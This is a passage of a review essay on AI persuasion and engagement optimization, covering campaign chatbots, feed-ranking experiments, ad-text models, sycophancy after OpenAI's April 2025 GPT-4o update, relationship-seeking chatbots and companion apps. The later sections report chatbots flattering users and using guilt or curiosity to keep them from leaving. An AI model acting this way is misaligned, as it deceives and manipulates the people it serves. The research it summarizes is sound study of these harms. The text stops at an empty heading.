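Campaigns could use AI persuasion openly in the 2026 US midterm elections. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

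Tadepalli argues that none of this had a visible effect. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand targeted. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the adverts had worked well, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

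Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. A door-to-door canvasser has none of these advantages. The claim covers only direct political and social media persuasion, not cases such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

The reply rate is the best evidence here, because it directly measures the step that survey experiments leave out. The election result is much weaker evidence. AI-generated adverts are still adverts, mainly cheaper to produce, so little can be learned from the spending figure about the conversations that did so well in trials. The result also can't show whether Republicans would have lost by slightly more without the adverts.

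Simon reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that being persuasive has become very easy, but getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. These difficulties would also limit good uses, such as helping people quit smoking or talking them out of conspiracy theories.

The evidence supports the first of Simon's bottlenecks better than the second. Kalla's overt conversation moved support for a policy by 21 points among people who had no choice about the topic, and the chatbots in the trials generally did better with opponents than with people who already agreed. Shifting people's views doesn't look especially hard once they pay attention, but making the change last is harder, since most of the effect of a single conversation can disappear within months.

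### How visible an effect would be

The absence of detected effects counts against AI persuasion only to the extent that people would have noticed the effects if they existed. Even if the chatbot in the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate had won over one in five of the people who replied, support among targeted voters would have risen by only 0.34 points. Neither polls that miss by four points nor an election result can reveal a change of that size. Tadepalli's evidence therefore makes a large shift unlikely but provides almost no information about whether there was a small one.

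Covert influence is even harder to detect. A user whose chatbot leans slightly toward one side has no unmodified chatbot to compare it with. Kalla could measure the effect only by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and surveying all of them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) says that chatbot companies own a large share of the data on how people use their products, and that conversation logs alone aren't designed to show what caused a change in behavior. Outside researchers mostly don't have the conversations, and a company that has them doesn't necessarily know what its users believed before and after them.

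The models that beat campaign adverts in trials had also been available for only a short time before the midterms. The operations in OpenAI's first report date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure is weak evidence about what a competent group could do with a model from late 2026, although a better model wouldn't by itself give such a group an audience.

Some kinds of influence don't need a large audience. A hiring manager has to read job applications, and the maintainer of a software project has to read proposed changes, so the persuader gets their attention almost automatically. Persuading one such person could do serious damage without affecting any poll. Fraud and recruitment resemble these cases more than they resemble an election campaign, and neither Tadepalli's evidence nor Kalla's experiment covers them.

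A company that controls a popular chatbot already has an audience. Kalla's 1-point effect is small for any one person and may be zero. If it is real, the same effect across 42 million users, the number YouTube estimated an advert could reach in a month, would change about 420,000 people's answers on that policy, at least for a while. That is 20 times the 21,000 votes in the YouTube estimate, though that estimate uses a much larger discount and a longer delay. Kalla's chatbot also covered only one topic and didn't raise it itself. A company could cover many topics, or have its chatbot raise them, but the experiment doesn't show how much more effect that would have or how soon users would notice.

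## Feeds, headlines and adverts optimized for attention

Social media platforms can measure attention continuously and optimize for it directly. Experiments show that changing how a feed ranks posts often changes how much people use it, but the effects on political attitudes have been small or undetectable. People would rather cut some of their social media use, though nobody has worked out how much of that unwanted use comes from the ranking.

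### How an engagement-ranked feed works

A platform has far more posts than anyone will read, so it must choose which to show first. An engagement-ranked feed does this by predicting what the user would do with each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

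The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u, i) = \sum_{k} w_k \, p_k(u, i)$$

Here p_k is the predicted probability that user u takes action k on post i, and w_k is how much the platform values that action. The platform puts the post with the highest score at the top of the feed. In the general formula for optimized inputs, X is the set of available posts, the weights define s, and the prediction model is the surrogate for the user.

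Suppose a feed ranks three posts, counting each like as 1 and each repost as 2. In this invented example, the middle columns give the predicted number of each action per 100 views.

| Post | Likes | Replies | Reposts | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20 | 2 | 1 | 24 | 32 |
| A report on a local election | 8 | 1 | 4 | 17 | 21 |
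| An insult to the other party's voters | 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 48 |

Raising the weight of a reply from 1 to 5 moves the insult from last place to first, although the posts and the predictions stay the same. The engineer who raised the weight may have seen replies as a sign of good conversation.

The system then retrains on what users did. Someone who sees the insult first is more likely to reply to it, and the model learns that this person replies to insults. It gets much less data on how the person would respond to the election report, which they may never have scrolled down to. Authors can also see which posts do well and write more like them.

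Facebook changed its ranking to favor "deeper" engagement such as comments and reactions, and announced the change under the title "Bringing People Closer Together". In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about the opposing political side were particularly good at drawing comments and reactions, above all the "angry" reaction. They conclude that the change may have helped hostile posts, but they could not see the ranking system.

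### Experiments that changed the ranking

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help, and also switched the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026).

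Other researchers kept the platform's own feed and rearranged it with a browser extension. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to detect eight attitudes in political posts, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. The extension moved posts expressing at least four of these attitudes down the feed for some users and inserted extra posts of this kind for others. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a larger experiment with five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X.

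| What changed | People and duration | Effect on use | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | More than 20,000 on each platform, three months | Substantially less time | None detected |
| X's algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 1,206, seven weeks | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
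| X's algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 3,759, seven weeks | Engagement down 0.06 standard deviations, not significant | None detected |
| Hostile posts moved down on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 727, one week | Somewhat less time in the published version | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Hostile posts added on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 529, one week | No significant change in time | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
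| Five alternative rankings (Prosocial Ranking Challenge) | 9,386, six months | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Polarization down 0.03 standard deviations |

The degrees are points on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People used it to rate the other party's supporters.

The platforms' own algorithms hold attention. The posts that X's algorithm selected had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for the posts in the same users' chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues also cite Twitter's internal tests, in which the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

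The evidence on hostile posts is less consistent. The 2024 version of Piccardi's paper reported no significant change in time spent in either group. According to The Decoder and ScienceBlog, the version published in *Science* found that people with fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a clearer result when they hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer adverts, which gives a platform a financial reason to keep such content.

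The Prosocial Ranking Challenge concludes that a platform can reduce polarization without losing engagement. Its results support this for X, where active use rose, but not for Facebook or Reddit, where it fell. Each change was less than half a minute a day, and the team doesn't know why the platforms differed. People shown the alternative rankings also reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations.

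### Why switching the algorithm off may come too late

For years, the best evidence on how feeds affect attitudes came from experiments conducted with Meta, which suggested no effect. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarizes two related experiments, in which people saw fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Their political attitudes didn't change in either experiment.

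Gauthier and colleagues suggest why such experiments can find no effect even if algorithms do influence people. When the researchers switched X's algorithm on, people began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Someone who switches the algorithm off after years of using it still follows the accounts it led them to, so much of its influence remains. Nearly all of Meta's users would have been in that position.

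The main weakness of this explanation is that the two groups on X were self-selected. The algorithmic feed was the default, and the 24% who had left it were older, better educated and more frequent users of X. Reweighting the groups to match on such measures didn't remove the difference in results. But people who change a default may also differ in ways that no survey measured, such as wanting more control, and may respond differently to the same posts.

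The change in opinion is fairly well supported. People assigned to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have an unfavorable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The effect seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. Seven weeks with the feed had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, about a third of the effect of a single conversation with Kalla's openly persuasive chatbot (0.36) and over three times the effect of his covert chatbot. The studies measured different outcomes, so this comparison is only rough.

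The algorithm modestly increased the share of conservative posts, from 14.6% in the chronological feed to 17.1% in the algorithmic one, and the share of liberal posts from 32% to 33%. It changed the sources of posts much more. News organizations fell from 26.7% of posts to 11.3%, and political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

These results don't show whether anyone at X wanted opinion to change. If activists draw more replies and likes than newspapers do, an algorithm that maximizes engagement will promote them, and any change in opinion is a side effect. Strictly speaking, the feed would then be steering attention but not belief, since nobody had chosen the belief in advance. The owner's preferences could also have influenced the ranking, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of maximizing engagement. A platform where the most engaging activists were on the left might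 push opinion to the left instead.

### Why attitudes move less than attention

A feed's algorithm gets feedback on attention within seconds, from every user and on every post, but it gets none on attitudes. In the experiments that set out to change attitudes, Piccardi and colleagues used a language model's assessment of each post to guess which ones would harden people's feelings, and the five alternative rankings relied on similar guesses. None of these experiments trained a feed on measured changes in belief, so their small effects are weak evidence about what a feed optimized to change beliefs could do.

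Moving down the posts guessed to be hostile cut people's exposure to them by 91%, and most participants noticed no difference in their experience of X. In small surveys within the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness, by 5 and 4 points out of 100, but these effects were gone by the survey after the experiment. The changes in warmth toward the other party did appear in that survey, a day later. These changes could be very small, because the 95% interval is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for moving posts down and 0.17 to 4.79 for adding posts.

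Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no change in hostility between the parties. The two results may be compatible, because swapping a whole feed changes a little of everything, including sports and entertainment, whereas Piccardi's extension changed only the posts most likely to affect hostility. The kind of attitude also matters. The University of St.Gallen, where one of Gauthier's co-authors works, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer. For example, few people had a firm view on the Trump investigations before 2023, but many had been Republicans for decades.

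The Prosocial Ranking Challenge compares its reduction of 1.5 degrees with Piccardi's 2.1, but the first figure measures the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, while Piccardi's measures warmth toward the other party alone. A change in feelings about one's own party would affect only the first. The paper also calls the effects of a changed algorithm "permanent", but the experiment supports only the claim that an effect was present over six months in which the new rankings stayed in place.

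These experiments probably understate the influence of ranking. The browser extensions worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the ordinary feed there. More importantly, each experiment changed only some participants' feeds. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently, and users would see different posts whichever feed they chose. An experiment that randomizes individuals can't detect this, because both groups read posts written for the existing algorithm.

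### Headlines and adverts

Ranking only selects from existing text, but publishers and advertisers can also optimize the text itself. In the 2010s, the news site Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and kept the one that drew the most clicks. Claire Robertson and colleagues analyzed 22,743 of these tests in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) and found that, in a headline of average length, each additional negative word was associated with a click rate about 2.3% higher.

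That is a relative figure. The average click rate was only about 1.5%, so one more negative word brought roughly one extra click per 2,800 views. Upworthy randomized whole headlines rather than single words, so headlines with more negative words may also have differed in other ways. Still, an editor who always keeps the headline with the most clicks will drift toward gloomier headlines over thousands of tests, even if no one notices.

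Meta's model for writing adverts takes this further because it learns the pattern and then writes new text to fit it. Jiang and colleagues trained its click predictor on pairs of competing texts. If r is the predictor's score for a text, the standard method for such pairs assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the texts that actually won get the higher predicted chances. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that version was worse at telling similar texts apart, which is what the scores are meant to help the writing model do.

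In Meta's trial, advertisers with this model had a click rate of about 3.3%, against 3.1% for those with the imitation model, but better wording may not be the only reason. Advertisers were free to ignore the suggestions, yet those with this model created 18.5% more versions of their adverts (an average of 19.9, against 16.8), while the number of separate adverts stayed the same. Meta's delivery system favors whichever version performs best, so the extra versions alone could have raised the click rate. The trial doesn't separate this effect from that of the quality of the texts.

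The advertiser's choice is also the only point at which a human reviews the text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future predictor could weight clicks by how likely advertisers are to select a text. The model would then learn to appeal to advertisers as well as customers.

The click rate doesn't measure whether people were glad they clicked. This limitation applies to nearly all the results above, and it matters most for feeds, because people spend far more time on them than on any single advert.

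### What people say they want to see

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm showed users what they wanted to see. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

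Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (by 0.18). The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier (by 0.75), and its selection left people with a worse opinion of their political opponents (by 0.17). The study measured reactions immediately after people read each tweet, so it doesn't show that the effect lasted.

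A more recent study supports the same conclusion. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and asked them about their values. According to 404 Media, posts from accounts that people followed reflected those values, while posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against them. One reason is that an angry reply counts as engagement, as in the three-post example, so the algorithm shows the person who wrote it more posts of the same kind.

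Ranking posts by users' stated preferences doesn't clearly solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. People may also claim to want more respectable reading than they really do.

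A further limitation is that ranking posts by their individual scores, however those scores are weighted, doesn't ensure a balanced feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should put first. They judged a feed as a whole, for example by whether its viewpoints were balanced.

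### Use that people would rather cut

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) measured how much of people's total social media use is unwanted, which opinions about single posts don't reveal. The 2020 experiment involved about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The economists looked for two components of addiction. One is *habit formation*, where using something now increases later use. They paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

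The other component is a *self-control problem*, where people plan to use something less and then fail to. Another group could set daily limits on their own apps, which took effect the following day. Although nobody paid them to, 89% set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which people who fully controlled their own use would have no reason to do.

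*Digital addiction: Evidence and policy implications* (2026), a policy paper by the same three economists, restates the main estimate that people would use these apps 48 minutes less per day (31%) if they had no self-control problems. This figure comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment, and the limits themselves reduced use by less than half that amount. The estimated reduction was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

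The participants had answered adverts on Facebook and weren't typical Americans, although adjusting for their demographics made the estimate larger. The researchers guided them through setting their limits, and a tool they had to find in their phone's settings would probably have had less effect. The estimate may instead be too low, because the experiment took place before short videos spread across most platforms and included no children.

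The experiment's main limitation here is that it never changed a feed. People also overeat and go to bed too late when no algorithm is involved, and the 31% includes time in web browsers. The estimate shows that minutes of use are a poor measure of what people want, but not how many of the unwanted minutes a chronological feed would have prevented.

People can benefit from a product even if they use it more than they want to. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the US. They cite estimates that the benefits of a single platform to its American users can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People who cut their use during the experiment reported better concentration, but no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

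The policy paper distinguishes engaging features from addictive ones. Both increase the time people spend, but an engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time in future, while an addictive one makes them want to restrict it. In principle, a platform could test which kind of feature autoplay is by giving it to a random half of its users and comparing the time limits each half then sets. Engagement scores don't distinguish between the two kinds, and neither do scores based on return visits to a chatbot.

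### What a verdict establishes

Courts have begun to consider the same distinction. In March 2026, jurors in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. According to Allcott and colleagues, this was the first social media addiction case to reach trial, with thousands of others pending.

A civil jury decides whether a defendant is legally responsible for harm to a particular plaintiff, and it normally has to find this only more likely than not. The verdict means that one jury held the two companies' design choices responsible for harm to one person. It doesn't bind the juries in the other cases. It also doesn't show how often such harm occurs, or how much of it comes from ranking rather than from autoplay, endless scrolling or what other users post.

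The verdict could still change what platforms optimize. Until now, a feature that kept people on a platform longer than they wanted brought in advertising revenue at little cost to the company. If juries keep awarding damages, such features become a financial risk, and companies will have a reason to find out which of their features people would rather do without. They already hold most of the data needed to do this, and Allcott and colleagues argue that independent researchers should have access to it too.

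## Chatbots tuned on user approval and attachment

Companies train chatbots partly on what users approve of, and users tend to approve of agreement. This training can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, even if nobody at the company wants it. In experiments, people trusted sycophantic chatbots more and were more eager to use them again. The harms researchers have measured are mostly modest. There are reports of users drawn into delusions, but nobody can tell from these reports how often this happens.

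### How approval becomes a target

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT, first on examples of ideal answers and then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

In simplified form, the reward for a reply x is

$$R(x) = (1 - w)\,q(x) + w\,a(x)$$

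where a(x) is the approval users are likely to give, q(x) combines all the other signals, and w is the weight on approval. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to sell an invention. In this invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on q and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.2 on approval, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With a weight of 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The developer may have raised the weight to catch replies that annoyed people, without thinking about flattery at all.

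Chatbots can learn to flatter users even if users don't want flattery. If users press the thumbs-up button slightly more often when a reply agrees with them, training on many conversations can reinforce agreement. Training on human ratings can also make wrong answers more convincing to the people who rate them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

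The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and didn't report testing the update without the new signal, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

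Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures are close to what the new signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the positive user data.

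By Sunday, April 27, after two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI still planned to use user feedback, but said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

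### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy was common well beyond that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

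Cheng and colleagues report that, across all their tests, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design, and a relative increase over zero is undefined. On general advice questions, the rate also excludes replies that took no explicit position, which left only about 885 of 3,027 questions for a typical model.

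In one experiment on how such replies affect people, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to either endorse or disapprove of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions were 1.04 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the replies 9% higher, trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

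Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their judgment were larger, perhaps because they had no memories of the dispute to weigh against the reply. Telling some of them that a human had written it made them trust it more, but didn't change how much it influenced them.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared support with condemnation. According to the 2025 version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who had been right in the real conflicts either, so greater confidence was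 not necessarily a mistake.

In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly surer than users of the neutral one. In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. These outcomes differ somewhat from Cheng's, but they suggest that disapproval produced a good part of the effect on people's confidence.

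In the longer trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent as much time with others as before. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as an equal alternative to friends and family for advice. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge human company. The 0.19-point difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs replication.

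When 500 other people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that trained on this choice would make its chatbot more sycophantic, and would not learn from it how users felt about their friends three weeks later.

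Users can't easily correct for sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which people were unlikely to notice it as it happened. In Cheng's experiments, people often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Approval can also reward a chatbot for acting like a friend. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested the effects of this over a month (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They did not train a model on ratings. They instead controlled how strongly it sought a relationship, by changing the numbers with which it represents text internally:

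$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is a direction the researchers trained to correspond to relationship-seeking, and λ is the strength of that direction. At λ = 1, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have lived experiences and showed interest in building a bond. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal, like a tool. At λ = 0, it was the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Unlike a written instruction, this setting is hard for users to override by asking the model to behave differently.

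The 2,028 participants, chosen to resemble the UK's adult population, each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero).

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Average difference (points) | Change during the month |
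|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | None detected |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with relationship-seeking ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with relationship-seeking ones |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after the month |

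People enjoyed the friendly versions less as the weeks passed, yet became more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" increasing while "liking" declines, a pattern known from research on addiction.

The figures support this, with some qualifications. Ratings of how engaging the friendly versions were fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing of the gap came from the colder versions' higher ratings. Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and the extra rise for friendlier ones was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

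About 23% of participants became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern that averages can hide. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For friendly chatbots combined with personal conversations, they estimate one more for every 11.

Using a friendly chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by a researcher at the institute, describes the results as "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues are more careful, noting that a stronger dose of an addictive substance usually increases dependence, while the most relationship-seeking version of the chatbot put people off. Attachment peaked at about half strength. The researchers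 estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at 0.28, not far below that peak.

The trial matters for training because developers usually collect ratings after short, single interactions. In the first session, the friendly versions led by 11 points on engagement, nearly three times their lead at the end of the month. A developer who relied on first impressions would greatly overestimate how much people would enjoy a friendly chatbot in the long run, and would miss the attachment entirely.

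Ibrahim and colleagues found, by contrast, that people felt more understood by a chatbot as the weeks passed. One possible reason for the difference is that Ibrahim's sycophantic chatbot agreed with people, whereas Kirk's friendly versions talked about themselves and claimed experiences that a machine can't have. Memory probably doesn't explain it, because Ibrahim's chatbots forgot each conversation and memory had little effect in Kirk's trial.

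Other studies of long-term use are harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, the heaviest users were lonelier, socialized less and showed more signs of emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have used it more.

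### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, have optimized directly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at Chai Research, describes how the company did this with GPT-J, an early open model.

The developers wanted a reward model that could predict whether a reply would engage the user. Paying people to label millions of replies would have been expensive, so they took labels from users' behavior. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. Other versions used star ratings, or whether the user asked the chatbot to try again. The reward model then picked each reply from several drafts, typically four in the early tests. The same method later made some political chatbots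 more persuasive.

Chai compared the system with the same chatbot without a reward model, using groups of at least 10,000 new users to measure retention, the share of users who return on later days. The reward model made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. More training data helped a great deal. A small reward model trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50%, though part of the gain came from showing it more of each conversation.

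These are large effects for a weak model and a simple form of optimization, and they come from real users rather than paid volunteers. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer because they enjoy the conversation. That may often be true, and higher retention fits it, but a label based on whether someone replied doesn't show whether they did so out of enjoyment or for another reason.

### When people try to leave

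*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye, a moment when those reasons are easier to separate. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell such as "goodbye" or "gtg", which signals to the app that the user is about to leave.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps, exchange four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the farewell were emotionally manipulative. These replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none.

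De Freitas and colleagues consider this a tactic that companies have an incentive to use, since most of the apps earn money from adverts, subscriptions or extra features. The audit can't show whether anyone designed it. Training on engagement could have produced it, but so could the romantic fiction and role-play that chatbots learn from. On some apps, users create the characters and may have written them to be clingy.

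To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Complaint that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
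| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. The hint kept them there by making them curious, while anger accounted for some of the extra replies to the other messages. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying out of politeness, and one told the chatbot "You have been more than enough" while trying to leave.

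Under Chai's simplest label, all these replies would have counted as signs of an engaging message, even those that called the chatbot creepy. Optimizing a chatbot to keep people talking could therefore lead it to use emotional pressure, even if its designers gave no examples of it. Whether this happened at Chai is unknown. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells of the five apps that used them, which does not support the idea that its training made it unusually manipulative.

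The practical effect in this experiment was small, at most about 80 extra seconds. The participants were also paid, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they had less reason to leave than someone who needed to go. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app and criticize it to others. A company that scored messages by what users did in the next minute would miss this. Measuring retention over months might show that the tactics didn't help.

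### Reports of users drawn into delusions

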